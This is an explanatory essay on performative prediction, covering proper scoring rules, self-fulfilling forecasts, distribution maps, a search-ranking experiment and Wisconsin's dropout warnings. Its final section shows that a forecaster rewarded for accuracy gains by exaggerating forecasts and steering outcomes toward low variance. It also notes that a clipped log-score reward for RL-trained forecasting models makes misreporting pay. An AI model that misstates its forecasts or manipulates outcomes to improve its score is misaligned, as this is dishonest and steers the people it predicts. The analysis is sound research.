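# Performative prediction and why rewarding accuracy favours low-variance outcomes

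## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative when publishing it or acting on it changes the probability of the outcome it describes. Credit scoring is a common example. When a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020, opens with this case and brought the problem into machine learning.

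This is awkward for the bank because two different predictions can look equally accurate in its records. Suppose 10% of a certain group of applicants would default at the ordinary rate and 20% at the higher rate. If a model assigns them all a 20% risk, they get the higher rate and 20% of them default, so the prediction looks exactly right. If the model had assigned them a 10% risk, they would have stayed on the ordinary rate and 10% would have defaulted. That prediction would have looked just as good, but half as many people would have lost their credit.

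Whoever builds the predictor therefore has to decide whether its score should match the default rate that would hold if nobody saw the score or the rate that follows once the bank has acted on it. If several scores would each come true, someone has to choose among them. Whoever judges the predictor has to work out how much of a good record comes from knowledge of borrowers and how much from the bank's effect on them. A predictor rewarded only for accuracy can increase its reward through either one, and doing so through the bank's effect on borrowers favours outcomes with little variance.

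A forecast is self-fulfilling when issuing it moves the outcome toward the forecast, and self-defeating when issuing it moves the outcome away. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. Many forecasts do neither. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948), uses the example of Halley's comet, since predicting its return does not affect its orbit.

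### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

The standard tools for judging forecasts suit the comet better than the bank. An event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), with true probability q, has variance q(1 − q), the expected squared distance between the outcome and its average. Variance is zero when the event is certain or impossible and peaks at 0.25 when q is one half. Entropy, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), measures the same uncertainty in units of information and also peaks at one half. Both are properties of the event rather than of any forecast about it.

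Now a forecaster announces a probability p. The squared error is (p − y)², which forecasters call the Brier loss, and lower is better. Averaging over the two possible outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is the variance, which does not depend on p. The forecaster can only reduce the first term, which is zero only when p = q. If q is 0.3, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.21. Forecasting 0.1 or 0.5 instead raises the loss to 0.25, and forecasting 0 raises it to 0.30. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI agents on prediction-market questions, uses the Brier loss for this reason. An agent can raise its trading profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, even if its forecasts are poor, but it cannot improve its expected Brier loss by misreporting what it believes.

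A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Under absolute error, |p − y|, the expected loss at q = 0.3 is 0.3 + 0.4p, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = 0.

The other widely used strictly proper rule is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. An honest forecaster's expected log score equals the entropy of the event, just as the expected squared error equals its variance. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea of proper scoring to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly, and to John McCarthy, who first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

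These rules now also serve as training rewards, and small changes to them can remove the incentive to report honestly. *AlphaBet* (2026) covers language models trained by reward (reinforcement learning) to forecast events. One of its reward options is a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, to keep the penalty finite. But if an outcome's true probability is below that floor, the forecaster can expect a slightly better score by reporting zero for it and moving the difference to the other outcomes. Squared error needs no floor, so honest reporting still earns the best expected score.

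Calibration is a separate requirement. An event should happen on about 30% of the occasions when a forecaster gives it a 30% chance. A calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful, since someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but tells nobody anything about today. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore pair calibration with sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts on particular outcomes. They also warn against comparing scores from different sets of situations, because some weather is easier to predict. A mediocre forecaster in a desert can outscore an excellent one on a coast with changeable weather. Unlike a weather forecaster, the bank can influence the borrowers whose behaviour it predicts.

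### When the probability depends on the forecast

The calculation above treats q as a constant. To drop that assumption, write f(p) for the true probability of the event once the forecast p has gone out. This is the response function, and the expected squared error becomes

$$(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

Both terms now depend on p, so the argument for honesty no longer holds. It is also not obvious what an honest report would be, since the probability isn't settled until the forecaster chooses what to report.

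*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains two simple response functions. In the first, the probability drifts toward the forecast: f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where q is now the probability the event would have had with no announcement and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. Inflation forecasts plausibly work like this. In the second, extreme forecasts push the probability back toward one half:

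$$f(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\psi(p) + (1-\psi(p))\,q, \qquad \psi(p) = 4(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2.$$

The motivating case is an election in which a near-certain forecast persuades the favourite's supporters to stay at home.

Suppose the favourite would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes 90%, the true chance falls to about 64%. If the pollster publishes 64% instead, the favourite's supporters are worried enough to vote, and the chance rises back to about 87%. For this f, the forecast that remains correct once published lies in between, at about 78%. Such a forecast, where f(p) = p, is called a fixed point.

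If α is below 1, the fixed point in the drift model is q, so the pollster could publish the private estimate unchanged. In the election, however, the public forecast has to differ from the private one by twelve points.

### Whether a correct public forecast has to exist

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that anyone could find such forecasts for an economy. In a 1928 book, quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), he argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty endlessly trying to guess what the other will guess. He later used the same example in game theory, which he founded with the mathematician John von Neumann.

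Twenty years later Merton described the opposite danger, forecasts that make themselves come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy and defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief true. His definition is narrower than the one above, because it requires the belief to be false at the start. Merton also noted that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. The lender in the opening example could do the same with its default records. Merton mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, as "suicidal" prophecies. Later writers gave the idea other names, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's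 "Oedipus effect" among them.

Two separate papers answered Morgenstern mathematically in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about market prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published poll can create a bandwagon or rally support for the underdog. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability the argument needs only a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce.

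On a graph of the resulting probability f(p) against the forecast p, fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, f(p) = p. Both axes run from 0 to 1. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Formally, g(p) = f(p) − p satisfies g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0, so by the intermediate value theorem there is a p* with g(p*) = 0.

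This refutes Morgenstern's conclusion for continuous responses. People do react to forecasts, as he observed, but their reactions need not make every possible forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani went further and concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions", meaning forecasts that nobody announces (quoted in Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

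That seems too optimistic. Palacio-Vera objects that to compute the fixed point, a forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much the public will believe the announcement. A correct forecast can therefore exist even if nobody can find it. The pollster above needed the exact formula for voter complacency, which no real pollster has.

There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose the chance that a bank fails in a run, given a published forecast p, is f(p) = 0.02 + 0.96(3p² − 2p³). This chance is low if the forecast is reassuring and high if it is alarming, and it rises steeply in between. Since f(p) equals p at about 2%, 50% and 98%, any of these forecasts would be correct if published. The existence proof gives no basis for choosing between a forecast that leaves the bank sound and one that ruins it. Public prediction here isn't limited by the ability to predict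 correctly in private. In Palacio-Vera's model, when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, a fully believed public forecast can come true even where a correct private forecast is impossible.

The assumption of continuity is also open to doubt. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics, among them Richard Henshel in 1995, think continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result rarely applies. Reactions can easily jump when someone acts on a threshold. Suppose a health ministry closes schools whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak reaches 50%, and closures cut the true chance from 80% to 20%. The true chance is then 80% after any forecast below 50% and 20% after any forecast of 50% or more, so no forecast can be correct.

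Randomising the forecast partly solves this problem. If the ministry's forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 49.9% and 50%, outbreaks follow half the time, almost exactly matching the average forecast. But the outbreak rate is still 80% after one of those forecasts and 20% after the other. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a general version of this result. A learner who can issue forecasts and observe the results can efficiently find randomised forecasts that agree with outcomes on a wide range of tests chosen in advance, however large the jumps in f. The 1954 papers had shown only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find it. Perdomo adds that forecasts can pass such tests and still be very poor.

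Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) was more guarded in *Predictability and Reflexivity* than in 1954, writing that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually".

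Economists nevertheless built on the 1954 proofs, most importantly John Muth in his 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match the predictions of the economic model that describes them. Sociologists studied the influence of predictions on what they predict and called it performativity. In their best-known case, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts, traders adopted the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, and their trading brought market prices closer to it. Statisticians and machine learning researchers mostly kept assuming that the data would stay the same whatever model they fitted.

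Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020. They replaced the response function with a distribution map, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several ways this setting differs from that of the 1950s economists, who considered one central forecast of one aggregate number. A lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and applicants may change their own features as well as their outcomes. The economists also assumed that a perfect private forecast was available, but a model with a limited number of parameters may be unable to predict everyone correctly under any conditions. In that case, the best available model for the data it produces may not have the lowest loss once each model's influence on the data is taken into account.

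## Describing how a prediction moves its outcome

A lender's scoring model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ, that determine what it predicts for any applicant. The distribution map D(θ) gives the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters θ. For the lender, this describes which applicants it would see and how often each kind would default. The response function f(p) is the simplest case, with a single forecast in place of the model and a single event in place of the data.

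Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which each case has one feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the event happens with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, then when X = +1, a model with θ = 0.2 predicts 70% and the event happens 72% of the time. A model with θ = 0.4 predicts 90%, and the event happens 74% of the time.

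### Who or what responds

The distribution map shows the result of deploying a model but not what caused it. In the coin-like example above, the prediction changes the outcome but not the features, which researchers call outcome performativity. The lender's interest rates work this way, since they cannot change an applicant's past.

Outcome performativity also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about them. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, point out that this assumption easily fails. If a school has a limited number of tutors, flagging one student as likely to drop out can take help away from another. A driver's travel time depends heavily on the routes that the navigation service recommended to everyone else.

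People may also change their features to get a better score, which researchers call strategic classification. The standard model starts from an applicant's original features x and supposes that the applicant picks new features x′ to maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), the benefit of the new score minus the cost of changing. In their credit simulations, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used a benefit of −θ·x′, so that applicants want a low risk score, and a cost of |x′ − x|²/(2ε). Setting the derivative to zero gives

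$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta.$$

Suppose the feature is the number of open credit lines, the model gives it a weight of 2, and ε is 0.5. Every applicant then closes one line. If closing it has no effect on their ability to repay, an applicant with four open lines now has the same risk as an earlier applicant with five, and the pattern the lender learned from past data is wrong. If closing it helps them repay, the outcomes change as well. The lender may have to wait years for repayment data to find out which happened.

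This model assumes that applicants know θ and respond to it exactly. Izzo and colleagues, whom Kehrenberg and colleagues quote, consider this unlikely unless the population "consists mostly of data scientists". Applicants usually see a decision or a score and react to that. In one alternative model, rejected applicants copy some feature values from other people at random.

The response can also depend on what the population experienced before. Borrowers may learn slowly how a new model treats them, so that the data after a year reflect both the new model and its predecessor. Brown and colleagues handled this case, which they called stateful, with a transition map that takes the previous distribution Q as well as the new model. One simple version is

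$$\mathrm{Tr}(\theta, Q) = \lambda Q + (1-\lambda)\,D(\theta),$$

where λ is the share of the population that does not react in a given period. Suppose a new model will eventually raise the default rate from 10% to 20%, and 70% of borrowers do not react in any given quarter. The rate is then 13% after one quarter, about 15% after two and nearly 17% after three. A lender that measured the effect after one quarter would find three of the eventual ten percentage points.

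The basic framework leaves out this history by assuming that a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it and whenever it is deployed. It also treats the data as already settled and doesn't specify how long settling takes, which might be hours for a traffic app and years for a lender. It attributes all change to the model, so it doesn't cover a recession that raises defaults. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) classifies such a change separately, as an exogenous shift. Anyone who estimates D(θ) from real data still has to separate exogenous shifts from changes the model caused.

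### Sensitivity

The distribution's sensitivity is how much it moves when the model changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues define it using the Wasserstein-1, or "earth mover's", distance between distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels.

Suppose that under one model, four equally large groups of borrowers owe 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand euros. Under another model the last group owes 6 thousand and the others are unchanged. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving a quarter of the earth by 2, so the distance is 0.5. If the two models' parameters differ by 0.25, the data moved by 2 units for each unit of change in the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if this ratio never exceeds ε for any pair of models:

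$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2.$$

For a single yes-or-no event, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two probabilities, so the smallest valid ε is the steepest slope of the response function, up or down. In the drift model, where the forecast pulls the probability toward itself with strength α, the smallest valid ε is α. It is 1.44 for the bank run, where the slope is steepest at a forecast of 50%, and 1.6 for the election, where the slope is steepest at extreme forecasts. No finite ε is valid for the health ministry that closes schools at a 50% forecast, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can move the chance of an outbreak by 60 percentage points.

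If the sensitivity ε is below 1, the response curve can cross the diagonal only once, so exactly one forecast stays correct after publication. The bank run has three such forecasts, which is possible only because the slope of its curve exceeds 1 in the middle. For models with many parameters, whether repeated retraining converges also depends on ε.

However, ε is a limited description of influence. It is a worst case over all pairs of models, including many that nobody would deploy. It depends on the units, so measuring debt in euros instead of thousands of euros multiplies it by a thousand. It also doesn't show the direction of the influence, so a model that pushes borrowers into default can have the same ε as one that keeps them out of it.

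### Why data from one model are not enough

A lender usually cannot tell from its records how strongly its predictions influence outcomes. Suppose that, in the one-feature example, the lender has only ever used the model with θ = 0.2. When X = +1, the event happens 72% of the time. That fits the true values, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, but it fits equally well if predictions have no effect (μ = 0.22, ε = 0) or three times the true effect (μ = 0.16, ε = 0.3). More data from the same model would make the 72% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between these possibilities.

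A second model lets the lender tell the three explanations apart. With θ = 0.4, they imply rates of 74%, 72% and 78%. If the lender switches from one model to the other, however, a recession between the two periods could produce the same difference in rates. It is safer to run both models over the same period and assign applicants to them at random.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved a general version of this problem for outcome performativity. They wanted to estimate

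$$M(x,\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat{Y}=\hat{y})],$$

the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely observing who received which prediction. A deterministic model gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, so the data never show what would have happened to them with a different one. It is like running a regression on two perfectly correlated variables. Without further assumptions, no amount of data can separate their effects.

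A forecaster that ignores the influence of predictions on outcomes becomes less accurate when the lender changes models. Suppose the outcome is a function of the features plus α times the prediction. Even if the forecaster learned perfectly from the old model's data, it has an additional expected squared error under the new model of α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and the predictions typically differ by 0.2, that adds 0.01. This additional error is zero only if predictions have no effect or both models make the same predictions.

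Randomisation solves this directly. If the lender adds noise to its scores, similar applicants receive different predictions, and the differences in their outcomes show the predictions' effect. Some organisations already add such noise to protect privacy. For each kind of applicant, the data support conclusions about any prediction the noisy model could have made, but not about others. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang acknowledge that for credit this would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which the rules for lenders do not currently allow.

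Unplanned variation in predictions can also help researchers estimate how a prediction affects its outcome. A college might predict a student's performance from a test score, which measures ability imperfectly. Two equally able students can then receive different predictions because one of them had a bad day. To use this difference, researchers have to know how the measurement error behaves.

Two other methods work even with a deterministic model, but they rely on assumptions about the shape of the effects. The first assumes that a feature's direct effect on outcomes is linear. If the model's predictions are a curved function of that feature and outcomes curve too, the curvature must come from the effect of the predictions. However, a lender can rarely be sure that the direct effect is linear. The second method, which is more widely used, compares people whose scores fall just on either side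 of a cut-off between two categories. These people are nearly alike except for the label they received, so comparing them gives the effect of the label near the cut-off. Applying the result to people far from the cut-off takes stronger assumptions.

To test these ideas, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang simulated an effect of predictions on income using US census data. They then trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the first model's predictions. When one of the conditions above held, the second model stayed accurate after they replaced the first. When none held, including the predictions as an input reduced accuracy. Because they chose the simulated effect themselves, the experiment shows that the method can work but does not measure how strong such effects are in reality.

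All of these methods need a record of what the model predicted for each person, and many datasets don't include one. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also advise organisations to change their models in small steps, because estimates of the effect become less reliable as a new model's predictions move further from those already tried.

### Performative power

An organisation can have a sensitive population and still be unable to move it far, because law or competition limits which models it can use. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring what a firm could actually do. For a population U and a set of available actions A, a firm's performative power is

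$$P = \sup_{a \in A}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_a(u))\big],$$

where z(u) is person u's data under current conditions and z_a(u) is what they would be if the firm took action a. In words, it is the largest average change that the firm could cause. Whoever uses the definition has to choose the population, the actions and the kind of change that counts. For a video platform, this could be the hours that viewers spend on a genre or the kinds of videos that creators make.

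The formula takes the largest effect over all available actions, so measuring the effect of any one of them gives a lower bound. If the lender in the opening example can move a group's default rate from 10% to 20% by changing its scores, its power over their defaults is at least 0.1. An investigator doesn't need to know how the lender makes its decisions or who its competitors are. This is much of the idea's appeal to competition regulators, who often struggle to define a digital platform's market.

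In theory, however, performative power depends heavily on competition. Hardt and colleagues modelled firms whose users change their features strategically. A monopolist can make users spend up to the full value of the service on adapting to its model, and it has most power if it can tailor decisions to individuals. With just two firms offering perfect substitutes, performative power can fall to zero, because users can leave instead of adapting. They also proved that a firm with little performative power gains little accuracy from accounting for its influence, compared with fitting its existing data.

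### Measuring the effect of search rankings

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how far a search engine can redirect people by reordering what it shows them. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without access to Google's systems.

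The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each results page before it appeared and randomly chose whether to rearrange it. Sometimes it swapped two ordinary results, and sometimes it hid advertisements or the box of shopping offers. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. If someone repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement. It recorded the positions of clicks but not the searches themselves. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unreliable records and each person's first four days. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

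Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its traffic. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, well over half. On pages with a shopping box, demotion, advertisements and the box together reduced its traffic by 66%, although only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from such pages. The effect of demotion seemed even larger on Microsoft's Bing, but there were too few searches to estimate it precisely.

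A search engine orders results partly by predicting which ones users will want, so the experiment also shows how such predictions can help make themselves true. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so checking a ranking against clicks would have supported several different rankings. Google's original order was still informative, since the result it ranked first attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

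Random assignment supports a causal interpretation much more strongly than click records alone would. The sample is less convincing, because the researchers recruited people they trusted, who knew the purpose of the study, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a demotion of two places. The experiment measured short-term clicks, so it cannot show whether people would eventually learn to look further down the page.

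### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Some predictions that look influential have a less clear effect. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used an early warning system to predict which middle school pupils would fail to graduate from high school on time. It gave each pupil a predicted probability of graduating and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Schools could focus their help on high-risk pupils, so the state wanted the high-risk predictions to be self-defeating.

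In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined about 215,000 pupils whose graduation results were known. The risk labels ranked pupils well, with nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The researchers compared pupils on either side of the cut-offs to find out whether the labels also changed outcomes.

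The system put a range of about 0.03 either side of each pupil's predicted probability. It labelled pupils high risk if the whole range was below 0.785, low risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. Pupils within 0.01 of a cut-off were so similar that chance largely decided their label.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
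|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the intended direction, and five points would be a substantial benefit. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The study also cannot rule out a ten-point benefit from the high-risk label. It compares neighbouring labels at the cut-off, so it does not measure the effect of the whole system or of a warning about a pupil at much greater risk.

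The system's predicted probabilities of graduation were consistently too low, and the gap seems too large for successful warnings alone to explain. Such warnings would contribute to it, because pupils who received help would graduate more often than predicted. But white pupils with a predicted probability of about 35% graduated around 80% of the time. Even if the five-point estimate applied to them, it would account for only a small part of that difference.

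The effect may have been weak because schools did not turn the warnings into useful help. Around two thirds of districts regularly used the system. The state recommended starting with high-risk pupils but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), neither prescribed what schools should do about the scores nor systematically recorded what they did. The data therefore do not show whether pupils received no additional help or help that did not work. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also cite a 2014 randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools elsewhere in the Midwest. After a year, the trial found slightly less chronic absence but no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades.

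### Work since 2025

Recent papers have improved the tools for such studies more than they have added measurements. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derived confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for settings where predictions influence the data. They also showed how to make these more precise by combining a small set of known outcomes with a much larger set of machine predictions, and tested the methods in numerical experiments. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions affect outcomes.

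Field experiments remain rare. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments. Building one would mean deploying many models and waiting for people to respond to each, which could be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most researchers instead take an ordinary dataset, often of loan applicants, and add a formula for how people react to the model, choosing the sensitivity themselves.

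## Why accuracy rewards predictable outcomes

In the lender example, either a 10% or a 20% forecast would come true, because the forecast determines which interest rate the borrowers pay. But the 10% forecast has a lower expected squared error. When a forecast matches the true probability, its expected squared error equals the variance of the outcome, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the 20% forecast. A lender who wants to minimize this error will announce 10%, and half as many borrowers will default as under the 20% forecast.

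Rewarding accuracy happens to favour these borrowers, but it can harm others. Suppose that in a riskier group 60% would default at the ordinary rate and 80% at the higher one. The variances are now 0.24 and 0.16, so the lender gets the lower loss by predicting 80% and charging the higher rate, even though more borrowers default. Squared error measures how hard the outcome is to predict, regardless of whether the outcome is desirable.

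The lender could choose between only two forecasts, and both were correct. When a full range of forecasts is available, the one with the lowest loss is usually wrong.

### Misstatement and variance

As before, the expected squared error of a forecast p that changes the probability of the event to f(p) is

$$L(p) = (p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

The difference p − f(p) is the misstatement, and the last term is the variance. A forecaster with no influence on the outcome can reduce only the misstatement, but one who influences the outcome can reduce either term, and may accept more of one to get less of the other.

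Suppose a ticket site forecasts the chance that a concert will sell out. If it announces 70%, the chance is 70%. Each further percentage point in the forecast makes fans hurry and adds a quarter of a point to the true chance, so that

$$f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25\,(p-0.7).$$

The honest forecast is the fixed point, 0.70, because it is still correct after publication. It does not have the lowest loss.

| Forecast | True probability | Squared misstatement | Variance | Expected loss |
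|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | 0.2050 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |
| 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.0506 | 0.1744 | 0.2250 |

At 0.80 the site overstates the chance by 7.5 points, which adds 0.0056 to its expected squared error. But the concert's outcome has also become more predictable, which lowers the variance by 0.0106. An announcement of 0.90 scores exactly as well as the honest one, even though it is 15 points too high.

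Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the same change differently, into learning, which means fitting the conditions that already exist, and steering, which means moving to conditions in which the loss is smaller. If the chance had stayed at 70%, raising the forecast from 0.70 to 0.80 would have been a mistake, because it would have increased the loss from 0.21 to 0.22. But moving the chance to 72.5% reduces the loss by 0.015, which more than offsets the 0.01 increase.

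Some platforms can influence outcomes by means other than the forecast itself. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a platform that predicts what a user will do and then pushes the user towards the predicted behaviour before the outcome is due. The ticket site could do this by announcing 80% and then emailing discount codes until the actual chance reached 80%. Its published accuracy would improve without it learning anything about concerts.

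These results do not depend on squared error. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the expected loss under any proper scoring rule into a term for the uncertainty of the outcome and a term for the distance between the forecast and the truth. For the log score, the uncertainty term is the entropy and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. As with squared error, a forecaster who can influence the event can accept an increase in one term to reduce the other.

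### Why a small exaggeration pays

Multiplying out the expected loss gives a shorter expression, L(p) = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p). If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero there:

$$2p - 2f(p) + f'(p)(1-2p) = 0,$$

which rearranges to

$$p = f(p) + f'(p)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function, or how much the true probability changes per unit change in the forecast. For the ticket site the slope is 0.25 everywhere, and solving the equation gives p = 0.80.

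The last term is the misstatement in the best forecast. It is zero only if the slope is zero, so that small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome, or if the forecast is exactly one half. In all other cases, a forecaster who gives an honest forecast between 0 and 1 could expect a better score by changing it.

Suppose the site exaggerates by 0.01 and announces 0.71. The true chance rises to 0.7025, so the forecast is off by 0.0075, which adds a squared penalty of about 0.00006. The variance falls by about 0.00101, nearly eighteen times as much. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the fall in variance grows roughly in proportion to it, so a small exaggeration adds very little penalty compared with its benefit. This advantage shrinks as the exaggeration grows, and at 0.80 another small increase would add as much to the penalty as it took off the variance.

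The equation need not hold at the ends of the range, because the forecaster cannot go any further. If announcing that an event is certain makes it certain, the announcement is honest and has a loss of zero. If the response is a straight line with a fixed point at one half, the honest forecast of one half has the lowest loss when the slope is below one half and the highest loss when the slope is above it.

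### The forecaster as a trader

A trader who owns shares in an event has the same incentive as a forecaster rewarded for accuracy, and the match is exact when accuracy is measured by squared error. Suppose a dealer sells shares that pay $1 each if the concert sells out. The price opens at 50 cents and rises by one cent for every 20 shares sold. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% keeps buying until the price reaches 70 cents. The trader ends up with 400 shares, bought at an average of 60 cents for a total of $240. Their expected payout is $280, so the expected profit is $40.

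If trading had no effect on ticket sales, the trader would stop there, since the next share would cost more than it was worth. The final price would show what the trader believes. But suppose fans respond to the price as they did to the site's forecast. Pushing the price to 80 cents means buying another 200 shares for $150. The chance of a sell-out is now 72.5%, so those shares are worth only $145 and the trader loses $5 on them. But each of the 400 shares bought earlier has gained 2.5 cents, or $10 altogether. The expected profit rises to $45, and the final price no longer shows what the trader believes.

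The site's expected loss is 0.25 minus this profit in thousands of dollars, which gives 0.21 and 0.205 as before. The squared error of a forecast p is (1 − p)² if the concert sells out and p² if it does not, so a sell-out lowers the error by 2p − 1. For a forecast of 0.70 this is 0.4, which is like owning 400 shares. The forecaster gains from a sell-out if p is above one half, loses if p is below it and is unaffected if p is exactly one half, which is why one half appears in the equation for the best forecast.

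A forecaster who makes a confident forecast therefore gains an interest in the outcome, even if they were indifferent to it beforehand.

### How much influence it takes

For any straight-line response with fixed point p* and slope α below one half, the best forecast is

$$p = p^* + \frac{\alpha\,(p^*-\tfrac{1}{2})}{1-2\alpha},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* derives a version of this formula that also includes fines for misreporting. Compared with honesty, the best forecast lowers the expected loss by

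$$\frac{\alpha^2\,(p^*-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}{1-2\alpha}.$$

For a concert with an honest forecast of 0.70, different amounts of influence give these results:

| Slope α | Best forecast | True probability | Expected loss | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.667 | 0.708 | 0.2083 | 0.0017 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.2099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.2050 | 0.0050 |
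| 0.375 | 1.000 | 0.813 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 |
| 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.0750 | 0.1350 |

Because the gain depends on the square of α, it is tiny when influence is small. Cutting the slope from 0.25 to 0.05 makes the site's influence five times weaker and its gain about 45 times smaller. A forecaster with little influence still has a reason to exaggerate, but it is very weak. Whether ordinary training would produce a predictor that acts on it is a separate question.

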